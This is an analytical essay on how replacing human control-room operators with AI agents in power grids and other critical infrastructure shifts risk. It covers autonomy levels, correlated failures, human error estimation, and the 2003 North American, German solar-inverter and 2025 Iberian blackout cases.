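# Replacing human operators with AI in critical infrastructure: how risk moves and how to judge the net effect

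## What it means for automation to move risk

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, railways, water, telecommunications and financial markets. People in control rooms run much of it, and machines do more of the work each decade. Most of that automation has been conventional, such as protective relays, signalling logic and trading programs that follow rules engineers wrote in advance. The newer question is whether an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal without approval of each step, should take over some of the work people still do.

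Replacing human operators with AI usually removes some failures and adds others. Risk displacement occurs when a change lowers one risk but creates or raises another, which often differs in size, timing or whom it harms. Net risk is the total risk after the change, counting both what it removed and what it added. A change can displace a lot of risk and still be well worth making.

### What the operators do, and who approves it

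Operators in a grid control room watch the power flowing through high-voltage lines. When a forecast shows a line going over its limit, they look for a remedy, such as switching another line or moving output from one power station to another, and test it in a simulation before acting. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), co-written by staff of grid operators and the Swiss railway, describes this as largely manual exploration that relies on experience. Mistakes can spread, because when a line disconnects, its power immediately shifts to other lines, which may then overload too.

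Staff in a railway signalling centre set routes for trains. The job gets hard when a train runs late or a fault closes a track, and they must decide which trains to hold and which to reroute. People on a trading desk decide what to buy and sell, but much of their work is now supervising the software that sends the orders. Traders and risk managers watch how much the firm has at stake, check whether prices make sense, and stop a program that has gone wrong.

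Engineers have long graded automation by level, from giving advice to acting without supervision. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later divided the functions a machine might take over into four: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A control room can automate the first almost completely and leave the last to people. The paper also points out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

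*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role that remains for the user.

- **Operator.** The engineer does the planning and asks the agent for a calculation when one would help.
- **Collaborator.** The engineer and the agent divide the work, and the engineer can take over the agent's part at any moment.
- **Consultant.** The agent plans and does the switching, and asks the engineer for expertise and preferences.
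- **Approver.** The agent turns to the engineer only in risky situations that someone specified beforehand.
- **Observer.** The engineer can watch.

For a control room, the important change comes in the middle of this list, when the user becomes a consultant. Feng and colleagues note that a consultant may have no way to take direct control, and can only pause the agent and ask for changes. They also treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, since developers can require even a very capable agent to ask before every action. A better model is therefore not in itself a reason to give the agent more autonomy.

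Leyli-abadi and colleagues use three broader levels for infrastructure: full human control with AI assistance, joint decisions, and full AI-based control. At the third level, the operator directs automatic functions without needing to see inside them, but the system must be able to hand back detailed control after a fault. Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is difficult in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). The example Leyli-abadi and colleagues give, GridOptions, is at the cautious end of the scale. In 2025 it was one of the first AI-based tools in a transmission control room. It gives operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines within the next 24 hours, and the operators choose one and carry it out.

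These scales are more useful for describing automation than for predicting its effects. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, accept that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. The scales also describe one user and one machine, and leave out how many sites the machine serves. A tool that only gives advice can still give ten control rooms the same bad advice at about the same time.

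### Trading one risk for another

Doctors have long known that treatment can injure the patient, and Graham and Wiener applied this idea to regulation in their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*. They use "target risk" for the danger a policy aims to reduce and "countervailing risk" for any danger the policy adds. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of the book, sets out their four types of countervailing risk. A risk offset undoes part of the reduction in the target risk. Risk substitution replaces the old harm with a new kind. Risk transfer moves the same kind of harm to other people, and risk transformation changes both the kind of harm and the people affected.

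This sorts risks by the type of harm and who suffers it. Assessors of automated infrastructure also need to know how often failures happen, whether they happen at the same time, and whether anyone causes them deliberately. Four kinds of shift, which can all occur in a single project, cover most of what matters: from frequent failures to rare ones, from scattered failures to simultaneous ones, from accidents to attacks, and from one group of victims to another.

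Car airbags show how a safety measure can move risk from one group of people to another, and the data on them are unusually good. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, cites US government figures from 1997 showing that driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. Airbags were a great success overall, but the passenger-side ones saved only about five people for each child they killed. Weakening the airbags would have spared children but left adults less protected. The better solution was to put children in the back seat and build airbags that adjust to the person in front of them, which lowered the risk to both groups. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, calls this a "risk-superior" move.

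An infrastructure operator could make a similar trade without noticing it. Automatic switching might spare the company's technicians some dangerous work but leave a distant hospital with a longer power cut. Graham and Wiener's explanation of why regulators miss such effects, as Esty reports it, fits this case well: the new victims are spread out or fall outside the regulator's remit, recent and visible disasters draw attention away from slower harms, and narrow laws may require an agency to consider only one risk. Esty found this explanation convincing but the proposed remedy weak. The advice to "treat the whole patient" is hard to disagree with but does not tell an official what to do.

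### From frequent failures to rare ones

Preventing small failures can increase the risk of large ones. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) describes a simulation in which this happened. Demand on the model grid grows slowly. Overloaded lines sometimes disconnect and push power onto others, and after each blackout the simulated engineers strengthen the lines involved. The researchers then blocked overload disconnections whenever fewer than ten lines were overloaded, to represent operators who had become better at clearing up small problems.

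Small blackouts became less common, but large ones became more common once the grid had settled into its new long-run pattern. Small blackouts had been prompting upgrades that kept some slack in the system, so with fewer small blackouts, the slack shrank. Dobson and colleagues compare this to a forest where crews put out every small fire while the brush builds up.

An AI agent that is very good at relieving overloads could have this effect even if nobody made a mistake. But the result comes from a simplified model, and Dobson and colleagues leave open how closely real grids follow the pattern. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, an analysis of 19 years of North American outages, questions the underlying theory that grids drift on their own toward the point where large failures occur. The simulation is a reason to keep investing in spare capacity after the small outages stop,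 but it gives no estimate of how much danger a real project would add.

### Ten sites and one shared system

Automation can turn scattered failures into simultaneous ones without changing the average number of failures. If ten sites are each run by their own staff, and each has a one-in-ten chance of failing in any year, independently of the others, then on average one site fails each year. If one shared system runs all ten sites instead, and has a one-in-ten chance each year of failing and taking them all down, the average is still one site failure a year.

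| In a given year | Ten independent sites | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| No site fails | 35% | 90% |
| Exactly one site fails | 39% | never |
| Two to nine sites fail | 26% | never |
| All ten fail | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| Average number of site failures | 1 | 1 |

This change would hardly show up in Graham and Wiener's scheme, because the harm is of the same kind, it falls on the same customers, and the expected number of failures has not moved. Its importance depends on how harm grows with the number of sites down together. Ten failures at once usually do more damage than ten failures over ten years, because repair crews and spare parts run short and there is no working site left to lend capacity. The damage may be about the same if every site serves its own customers and could never have helped its neighbours. If harm grew with the square of the number of sites down, the shared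 system would cause more than five times the expected harm of the independent ones (10 units a year against 1.9).

Real cases fall between the two columns, because human operators are not fully independent and copies of one AI system do not all receive the same inputs. Operators may, for example, use the same manual, take the same training course or work through the same heatwave. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual paper about much larger catastrophes, notes that failures may become correlated where institutions depend on shared models, but it does not estimate how strongly.

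Sharing a model or update channel between sites can also make deliberate attacks easier. To disable ten separately run sites, an intruder has to get into ten sets of equipment or deceive ten teams, whereas a shared model or update channel may let an attacker reach all ten from a single point of compromise. The attacker can also choose when to strike, such as on the coldest evening of the year, while a tired signaller makes mistakes at times largely unrelated to the damage they would cause. Past failure rates are a poor guide to this risk because they come from years when the shared target did not exist.

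### Are some accidents unavoidable?

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, makes the best-known argument that certain systems will fail badly however well people run them. Perrow developed the argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and it rests on two properties, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, as AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* summarises him, no single operator can immediately foresee an action's consequences. In a tightly coupled system, a process that has started must finish within a certain time, so nobody can stop to think. Perrow's *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) defines a normal accident as one in which everyone tries hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and tight coupling turns them into a cascade.

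Perrow's remedy is modularity, building a system from parts that can fail without causing the others to fail. He would abandon potentially catastrophic systems that cannot be split up, and he believed existing nuclear plants were among them. Ten separately run control rooms are ten modules. Putting one AI agent in charge of them all joins the modules together, even if there is no new physical connection between the sites.

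Perrow's claim is narrower than people often assume. He denies that Chernobyl and Fukushima were normal accidents, because in his view managers there had not tried hard to be safe. Fukushima's owner admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Excluding such cases makes the theory difficult to test, because investigators find some bad management in almost any disaster, and each such finding is a reason not to count the disaster as a normal accident.

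Other researchers replied by studying organisations that do dangerous work but seldom fail. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) examined flight operations on US aircraft carriers, where crews do complex, hazardous work under severe time pressure. They accepted that the case for "normal" accidents seemed well grounded in experience and theory, but argued that the carriers' performance "strongly challenges" the existing understanding of such organisations. Researchers in this tradition, who also studied air traffic control, credit technical expertise, stable procedures, a high priority on safety and constant attention to small problems.

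*Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original carrier studies looked at subunits, such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole organisation. A more awkward point for decisions about AI is that if reliability comes largely from the habits of experienced crews, removing the crew also removes some of the reliability, and the new system has to supply it in another way.

### Two views of the record

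One view is that automation has lowered total harm and that decision-makers should give this most of the weight. Airline safety improved about fivefold in the three decades after automated cockpits began to spread in the 1980s, to roughly one fatal accident in five million departures, although automation was not the only thing that changed. People who hold this view can accept everything above about displacement. Whipple, in *Redistributing Risk*, an early essay on how safety rules shift danger, accepted that many and perhaps most such rules work without conspicuously shifting it. Wiener was almost sure that three decades of risk regulation had helped more than it hurt. Human error injures people every week, and those injuries continue while a company waits for proof that automation won't cause any rare disaster.

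Total risk can fall while tail risk, the part that comes from rare, very large losses, grows. Blackouts show why an average can mislead. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) analysed records from 1984 to 2006. In the western grid, over the range of larger blackouts, doubling the size roughly halved the chance of a blackout at least that big. The cost of a blackout at least doubles when its size doubles, so the higher cost of larger blackouts at least roughly offsets their rarity. Carreras and colleagues found that western blackouts above 1,000 megawatts carried more total risk than medium-sized ones. They advise against using mean blackout size at all, because a few large events can change it so much.

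The first view has more data behind it, and the second explains why such data can be inconclusive. Wiener thinks regulators can learn by experience from regional disasters, though they can't risk doing so with disasters that might end civilisation. But learning from experience requires failures, and a shared system may go years without one. Suppose the ten sites switch to the shared system and five years pass without an outage. Ten independent sites would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of such a record, so it looks like a great improvement. But the shared system has a 59% chance of producing it, even with the same average number of outages per site as before.

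## Defining the job and measuring how well people do it

A few years without an outage prove little about a shared system, so an assessor can't judge one just by installing it and watching. The assessment starts before installation, with defining the job people do now and measuring how well they do it. The question "Can an AI agent run the control room?" is too broad to answer, because the job mixes tasks that differ in speed, difficulty and frequency.

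### Splitting the job into functions

A grid operator has at least four tasks. Operators watch alarms and work out which one points to the fault that set off the rest. They open and close breakers to steer power away from an overloaded line or to cut power to a line so that a crew can repair it. They adjust generators, transformers and other equipment to keep voltage within set limits. After a blackout, they restore supply by starting power stations that need no outside electricity, then reconnecting lines and customers in small blocks so that supply and demand stay balanced.

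For each function, the assessor records what the operator can see, what actions are available, who else has to agree, and how long there is to decide. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) defines the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect in 15 minutes, the operator has 14 minutes to choose a battery that responds within one minute, but only five to choose a power station that needs ten.

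A function usually needs to be split further. In *Electric System Control Room Operators*, Gonçalves and Maciel broke the work of restoring low-voltage supply into a hierarchy of tasks and predicted the errors an operator could make. They wanted the list for a training simulator, but someone assessing an AI agent needs much the same one.

Splitting the job's functions between people and AI has a drawback, because the functions support each other. An operator who switches lines every day learns how the network behaves and uses that knowledge in a blackout. Mussi and colleagues argue that the functions left to people must add up to a sensible role. If an agent takes over all the routine switching, the operator may be left waiting for an emergency while their skills fade.

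### Fixing the alternatives

The assessor then compares four arrangements for each function: people alone, people with AI advice, AI with human approval, and AI alone. "People alone" includes the existing protective relays and other conventional automation. The best arrangement can differ by function, so a company might let an agent control voltage by itself, require approval for switching, and leave restoration to people.

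The time needed for approval can change how useful the arrangement is. In the example above, if the operator needs four minutes to check a plan, the agent has one minute to propose using the power station. An operator who approves without checking saves the four minutes, but then the AI is in effect working alone. Mussi and colleagues say it is still an open question how far human oversight is feasible in practice, even as regulations increasingly require it.

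The people-only option should also be a good one, because it is unfair to compare a new agent with operators who have outdated screens if the company could replace the screens for much less than the agent costs. The job is also changing. *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators, who reported more active balancing work as the power system became more volatile. They saw automation as essential but worried about reliability, stress and skills. The sample is small, but the reported change in work is a reason to measure the baseline on recent work.

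### Counting errors properly

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) guide *Approaches to Error Avoidance* (2005) suggests the rate of switching errors as one measure of how well a utility and its control-room operators perform. A raw error count means little, because a utility that switches twice as often will make about twice as many errors at the same level of skill. The natural denominator for the rate is the number of switching steps.

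Protective relays already have published rates of this kind. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*, which covers the western North American grid, gives 53 misoperations against 1,223 operations, or 4.3%. That rate describes conventional automation and the people who set it up and maintain it, so it can't be used for control-room staff. A company will probably have to work out their rate from its own switching logs.

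The choice of denominator can change the result. Texas RE, which monitors grid reliability in most of Texas, reports automatic outages on 345-kilovolt lines both per circuit and per 100 miles of line. Between 2021 and 2025, the rate per circuit fell by 40%, from 0.80 to 0.48 a year, while the rate per 100 miles fell by 28%. The number of circuits grew about twice as fast as the mileage, so the average circuit became shorter and had less line that could fail. A company that installed an AI agent in 2021 could have attributed either a 40% or a 28% improvement to it, depending on which rate it used.

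A count of failures also leaves out how large each one was. Over the same five years, outages involving more than one line or transformer made up 19.0% of sustained outages on that network but 46.9% of the outage time. In 2025, one fire caused 85% of the outage time on 345-kilovolt circuits. An assessor should therefore record the duration and extent of each failure, and the customers it cut off, along with the count.

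There is almost no data on how well people perform some functions. Texas officials did not hold their first comprehensive exercise in restarting the grid from a total blackout until September 2025, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance*. Simulators can fill part of this gap. PNNL, a US national laboratory, used a simulated grid control room as a test case and recommended such simulators for evaluating decision aids as well as for training. The assessor can give comparable crews the same emergencies under each of the four arrangements and record how quickly they notice the fault, which wrong actions they take, and how long lines stay above their limits.

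Simulator trials are poor at measuring rare errors. If 30 crews handle an emergency without a mistake, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Crews in a simulator also know that something is about to go wrong, unlike crews on an ordinary night shift.

### Estimating an error probability

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will fail at a task when there are too few records to count the failures directly. One of the simpler methods is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which dates from 1985. It has nine generic types of task, each with a basic error probability, and 38 conditions that make errors more likely, each with a maximum multiplier. The assessor picks the task type and the conditions that apply, judges what share of each condition's full effect is present, and adjusts the multipliers to match. The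 basic probability is then multiplied by the adjusted multipliers.

Take an operator who must reroute power around a failed line. The nearest HEART task is moving a system to a new state by following procedures, with some checking, and its published error probability is 0.003, or three in a thousand. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, give a maximum multiplier of about 11 for time pressure and 3 for displays and procedures that are inconsistent in meaning. Suppose the assessor judges that 20% of the time pressure effect and 50% of the inconsistency effect are present:

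- Time pressure: 1 + 0.2 × (11 − 1) = 3
- Inconsistent displays: 1 + 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 2
- Error probability: 0.003 × 3 × 2 = 0.018

The operator will make a mistake about 1.8% of the time. Making the displays consistent would cut that to 0.9% without any AI, and the people-only option ought to include improvements like this.

The answer is less certain than it looks. A second assessor who put time pressure at 60% would get 4.2%. Bell and Williams raised the multiplier for inconsistent displays from 1.2 to 3 on the basis of a few studies. With the old value, the first assessor would have got 1.0%. Bell and Williams searched about 25,000 papers and other sources, found 180 papers that met their criteria, and judged 32 of the 38 conditions fit for purpose, including some for which they found no new evidence either way.

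HEART can also produce impossible probabilities for difficult tasks. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, an industry briefing, gives an average failure probability of 0.16 for a complex task that needs a high level of comprehension and skill. Multiplying this by 11 for extreme time pressure gives 1.76, which assessors cap at 1 because a probability can't be higher.

Bell and Williams report that validation studies found HEART estimates broadly in line with known data. The estimates seem accurate enough to rank tasks and to show which working conditions matter most, but not to determine whether a person or a machine is better when the two perform similarly. The multipliers come from experiments on people, so they do not carry over to an AI agent.

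### Does human error cause most accidents?

Supporters of automation often start from the claim that human error causes most accidents, and for road crashes they usually cite a figure of 94%. It comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015), a two-page note by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Investigators examined 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007 and normally assigned each one a single "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the collision and often the last failure in a chain. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, the vehicle in 2% and the environment in 2%, with the rest unknown.

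NHTSA warned in the same note that the critical reason is not the cause of the crash and does not assign fault. If a driver brakes too late on a badly lit road with worn tyres, investigators can record the late braking as the single critical reason, which leaves the lighting and tyres out of the total. The investigators also judged vehicles mainly by looking at the outside, so they could easily miss an internal fault. Mueller (2022), in *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*, notes that the sample covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight where someone called the emergency medical services and at least one vehicle needed towing.

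People misused the number despite the warning. Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) criticises organisations that cite it as the share of crashes drivers cause. A letter to Maine's legislature, with the NHTSA note attached, said that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%, and argued that vehicle inspections do nothing for safety.

Even a correct figure for driver error would not show how many crashes a machine would prevent. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, sorted the crashes in the same survey by type of driver error. Failure to perceive a hazard was the sole error in only 23% of crashes, and the driver was drunk, asleep or otherwise incapacitated in another 10%. Automation might prevent these crashes by detecting hazards better and removing the impaired driver. The other 67%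 could remain if designers let automated cars speed, misjudge other road users or choose the wrong manoeuvre as people do.

According to Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study*, a coalition that includes driverless-car companies objected to some of the study's assumptions. The objection is fair if readers treat the 33% as a forecast, because designers can program a car to obey the speed limit. But neither the 33% nor the 94% accounts for any new kinds of crash that driverless cars add. Only crash records from driverless cars can show the net effect.

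Grid statistics require the same caution. ReliabilityFirst, which oversees reliability in part of the eastern United States, attributed 39% of its region's 133 relay misoperations in 2024 to human error. The leading causes included wrong settings and equipment that technicians had left in the wrong state after working on it. Replacing the control-room operators with an AI agent would not prevent those errors.

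*State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a review of the research, concludes that the field must move beyond individual error to the failure of whole systems. The claim that "human error causes most accidents" mostly reflects where investigators stopped looking. A machine may still do better than a human operator, but showing that requires comparing how often each fails.

### What the incident record leaves out

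Incident records omit the failures that operators prevented. Suppose operators face 10,000 abnormal situations a year and mishandle ten. The records would show ten incidents, all caused by human error. An AI agent that replaced the operators and handled 99.8% of the same situations correctly would eliminate human error but mishandle twenty situations, doubling the number of incidents.

In January 2025, ice from a winter storm knocked out about thirty lower-voltage circuits in Texas, leaving the network exposed to some single further failures that had no ready remedy. The grid operator declared a transmission emergency, which lasted until staff worked out how to switch the network into a safer arrangement. Some customers in South Texas lost power. Texas RE counts the lost circuits, but outage figures can't include the larger blackout that might have followed if nobody had found the right switching.

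To estimate prevented failures, the assessor can sample logged interventions and rerun each in a simulator without the operator's action. Some lines would have disconnected and overloaded their neighbours, but others would have been fine, so counting every intervention as a prevented failure would overstate what the operators achieved. The same sample is also a good test for the agent, because it includes the situations in which the operator's action mattered.

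The record can also make human failures look more independent than they are. *Analysis of human reliability in power system switching operation* (Bao, Tang and colleagues, 2013) found that operators' actions during switching often depend on one another. A second person who checks the first one's plan against the same wrong diagram will probably approve it. Control rooms that share training, procedures and displays can also make the same mistake.

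Shared causes of error can make simultaneous failures much more likely without changing the average error rate. Suppose ten control rooms face the same kind of event, each with the 1.8% error probability from the HEART example. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten get it wrong is effectively zero. Now suppose each room errs 0.9% of the time in ordinary events, but in one event out of a hundred the shared display is misleading and each room errs 90% of the time. The average error rate is still 1.8%, but all ten rooms fail together in about one event in 290. The human baseline also needs an estimate of shared failures, or they will count only against the AI.

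Data for such estimates are scarce. Adams and Murchison, of Sandia National Laboratories, wrote that to their knowledge nobody had applied human reliability analysis to the electric grid, although Bao and colleagues had done so. Much more data are available for nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has compiled tables of human error data that cover dependence between tasks and recovery from errors.

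### Listing the failures before and after

The assessor can now draw up an inventory of failure modes, meaning the ways a person, device or program can fail. The inventory below is for an imaginary company with ten control rooms that is considering replacing its human operators, who work without AI, with one AI agent acting alone. The entries are illustrative, and each of the two arrangements in between would need its own inventory.

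| Failure mode | Trigger | Sites hit | Warning time | Recovery time | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before:** operator opens the wrong breaker | Misread diagram | 1 | None | Minutes | Local customers, repair crew |
| **Before:** crew misses the alarm that matters | Flood of alarms after a fault | 1, or more if overloads spread | Minutes | Hours | Local customers, then neighbouring areas |
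| **Before:** crews follow the same faulty procedure | Rare condition the procedure gets wrong | Up to 10 | Days, if one room meets it first | Hours | Customers in several areas |
| **After:** agent acts on old data | Delayed breaker reading | 1 | Seconds | Minutes to hours | Local customers, repair crew |
| **After:** faulty update | Release to every room at once | 10 | None | Unknown | Customers across the region |
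| **After:** intruder controls the update channel | Stolen supplier password | 10 | None | Days or longer | Customers across the region, including hospitals |

Two methods help fill in the rows. In the first, failure mode and effects analysis, the team lists every component, such as the data feed, the model, the link to the breakers and the update server, and asks how each could fail, what would happen next and how anyone would notice. The team should also ask how many control rooms depend on each component, which gives the "sites hit" column. This method is good at finding single faults but tends to miss accidents in which every part works as designed.

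Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, is better suited to those. The team first names the losses it wants to avoid and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls the grid, with the commands each controller can give and the information that comes back. For every command, it asks when harm could follow from:

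- failing to give it
- giving it
- giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stopping it too soon or continuing it too long

Finally, the team works out how each of these could come about. For example, the agent might open an overloaded line just as a neighbouring company's operator reroutes power to relieve the same overload, and the two actions together might overload a third line. Both decisions would be reasonable given the information available, and no component would have broken. The team can see the problem in the diagram because no arrow carries the neighbour's plans to the agent.

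Neither method supplies probabilities by itself, and the results of both depend on who takes part. Experienced operators should be included because they know about recoveries that were never recorded in the incident file. Even then, some cells will stay empty. If nobody has ever tried to run all ten control rooms by hand after a faulty update, the recovery time should be listed as "unknown" until the crews have tried it, even if a supplier offers an estimate.

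## Power grids: faster protection and cascades of automatic disconnection

Engineers have used conventional automation on power grids for more than a century, long enough to see both the harm it prevents and the risks it adds. When lightning or a falling branch causes a short circuit, a protective relay detects it and signals the breakers to cut off the line, typically in about a tenth of a second. No operator could react fast enough to prevent damage.

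Newer automation also restores power. On a local network, fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) locates the failed stretch of line, opens the switches on either side of it, and supplies the customers beyond the fault from another line. The US Department of Energy reported in 2014, based on five utilities' experience, that FLISR cut the number of customers who lost power in an outage by up to 45% and the total minutes they went without power by up to 51%.

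Those gains come from ordinary outages, where one line fails and neighbouring lines have enough spare capacity to carry its load. A strained grid may lack that capacity. A relay responds to conditions at one point, and disconnecting equipment there can push other equipment past its limit. This happened in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025, and German engineers narrowly avoided a similar failure between those years. None of these cases involved AI.

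### The 2003 blackout: a control room without alarms

FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had software that alerted its operators when a line disconnected or went over its limit. At 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003 the alarms stopped working, and nothing on the screens showed that they had. The server running them failed at 2:41 and its backup at 2:54. Staff restarted the system at 3:08, which seemed to solve the problem, but nobody tested whether the alarms were working again.

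Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected, each time pushing more power onto the remaining lines. Neighbouring companies telephoned about odd readings, but the FirstEnergy operators had no alarms and for much of that time believed their grid was sound. A separate problem had kept the regional coordinator's analysis software from giving usable results for most of the afternoon.

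Just before 4:06 p.m., a relay disconnected another major line, from the Sammis power station. The relay was meant to detect short circuits, but its settings could not distinguish one from a very heavy load at low voltage. Lines and generators then disconnected automatically across the region. The cascade ended within about seven minutes. Layton's engineering course, which reprints the official account, lists the losses as 508 generating units in 265 power plants. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimated that the blackout affected 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand.

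The alarm software had a flaw called a race condition, in which two processes could change the same data at the same time. According to The Register (2004), this could happen only within a window of milliseconds. The supplier's engineers took about eight weeks to find the flaw and had to slow the program down to reproduce it. Ordinary testing would probably have missed it. Every control room with the same version of the software had the flaw too.

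Investigators were reluctant to blame the software. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the body that oversees North American grid reliability, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and points to the decisions of people and organisations, including poor tree-cutting. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, the official final report's main conclusion was that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by cutting off power to part of the Cleveland area. But operators are unlikely to do that when their screens show nothing wrong.

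An AI agent that relied on the same alarms would have missed the same problems as the operators. One that checked the raw measurements might have done better, because FirstEnergy's data were still reaching its neighbours normally. A much simpler safeguard is a test signal that arrives every minute, so that operators notice when it stops.

### Germany's 50.2 hertz problem

The grid in continental Europe runs at 50 hertz. The frequency rises when power stations produce more than customers use, and falls when they produce less. German technical rules from the mid-2000s required owners of small solar installations to set their inverters, which convert the panels' output to alternating current, to disconnect at once if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This hardly mattered while there was little solar power.

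By 2011 more than ten gigawatts of German solar capacity had this setting. The continental grid kept about three gigawatts in reserve to cover sudden losses. On a sunny day, a small surplus of power could have pushed the frequency to 50.2 hertz and made the inverters disconnect together, turning the surplus into a shortage several times larger than the reserve. The frequency had passed that level in November 2006, when the European grid split into three parts and the frequency in the north-eastern part rose above 51 hertz, but Germany had much less solar power then.

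A government ordinance of July 2012 required grid companies to have about 315,000 solar installations, all those above ten kilowatts, retrofitted by the end of 2014. The new settings spread the disconnections over a range of higher frequencies, so that output would fall in steps. Estimates of the total cost ranged from about €65 million to €175 million, and customers paid it through their electricity bills. The total was high because there were so many installations to change; even the upper estimate is only about €560 for each.

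Each inverter followed the rules, so testing them individually would not have revealed the danger. The danger came from the number of inverters that shared the same setting, which is why an inventory of failure modes has a "sites hit" column. Copies of an AI agent could also share a threshold. Engineers could stagger the inverters' settings because the threshold was documented, but a trained model may change its behaviour at a point that nobody chose or knows about.

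### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

More than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power just after 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate, and published its final report in March 2026. AI did not cause the blackout. ENTSO-E attributes it to a combination of factors, chiefly weak voltage control and the automatic disconnection of generators in Spain.

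Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Too much of it raises the voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. Generators can absorb it, and so can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect to lower the voltage.

In the half hour before the Iberian blackout, power on the grid oscillated twice. Operators in Spain and France calmed the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that the operators were following a procedure agreed in advance. An AI agent trained to follow the same procedure would also have reduced the risk from oscillations while increasing the risk from high voltage.

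The voltage began to rise at 12:32. The sequence below combines timings from ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | What happened | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output; smaller ones reduce output or disconnect | About 700 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage | 355 MW |
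| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects | |

The three large disconnections removed 2,010 megawatts in 21 seconds. Each one also removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and set off the next. Many of the renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, as Spanish rules then required, so when their output fell they did less to hold the voltage down.

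Some of the disconnections should not have happened. POWER Magazine reports that the owners of some plants had set protection to act below the voltage the plants were required to withstand, or to act instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain let its main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts in some conditions, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age.

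Human operators, by contrast, could not act fast enough. They connected shunt reactors by hand, and had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage dip. According to ENTSO-E, only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect the rest. They would have had to notice the change, choose the reactors and operate the switches in the 57 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the first large disconnection.

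Automatic load shedding worked as intended but also failed to stop the collapse. It disconnects customers when the frequency falls, which helps if there is too little generation. It does not correct high voltage, and can make it worse by leaving the lines more lightly loaded.

The Iberian blackout therefore supports automating some tasks and being more careful with others. The panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors and told grid companies to check that protection settings do not disconnect generators needlessly. Conventional equipment can control the reactors, so a company considering an AI agent for voltage control should compare it with a grid that already has automatically controlled reactors.

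How much automatic reactors would have helped is open to dispute. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argued that its reactors worked correctly but could not replace the continuous voltage control that some power stations were supposed to provide. The company has an interest in this argument, but the panel did find that several large conventional generators fell short of what the rules expected. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger margin of reactive power, from any equipment, could have prevented the cascade. Red Eléctrica said in response to the final report that it "did not fail", as quoted in Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026).

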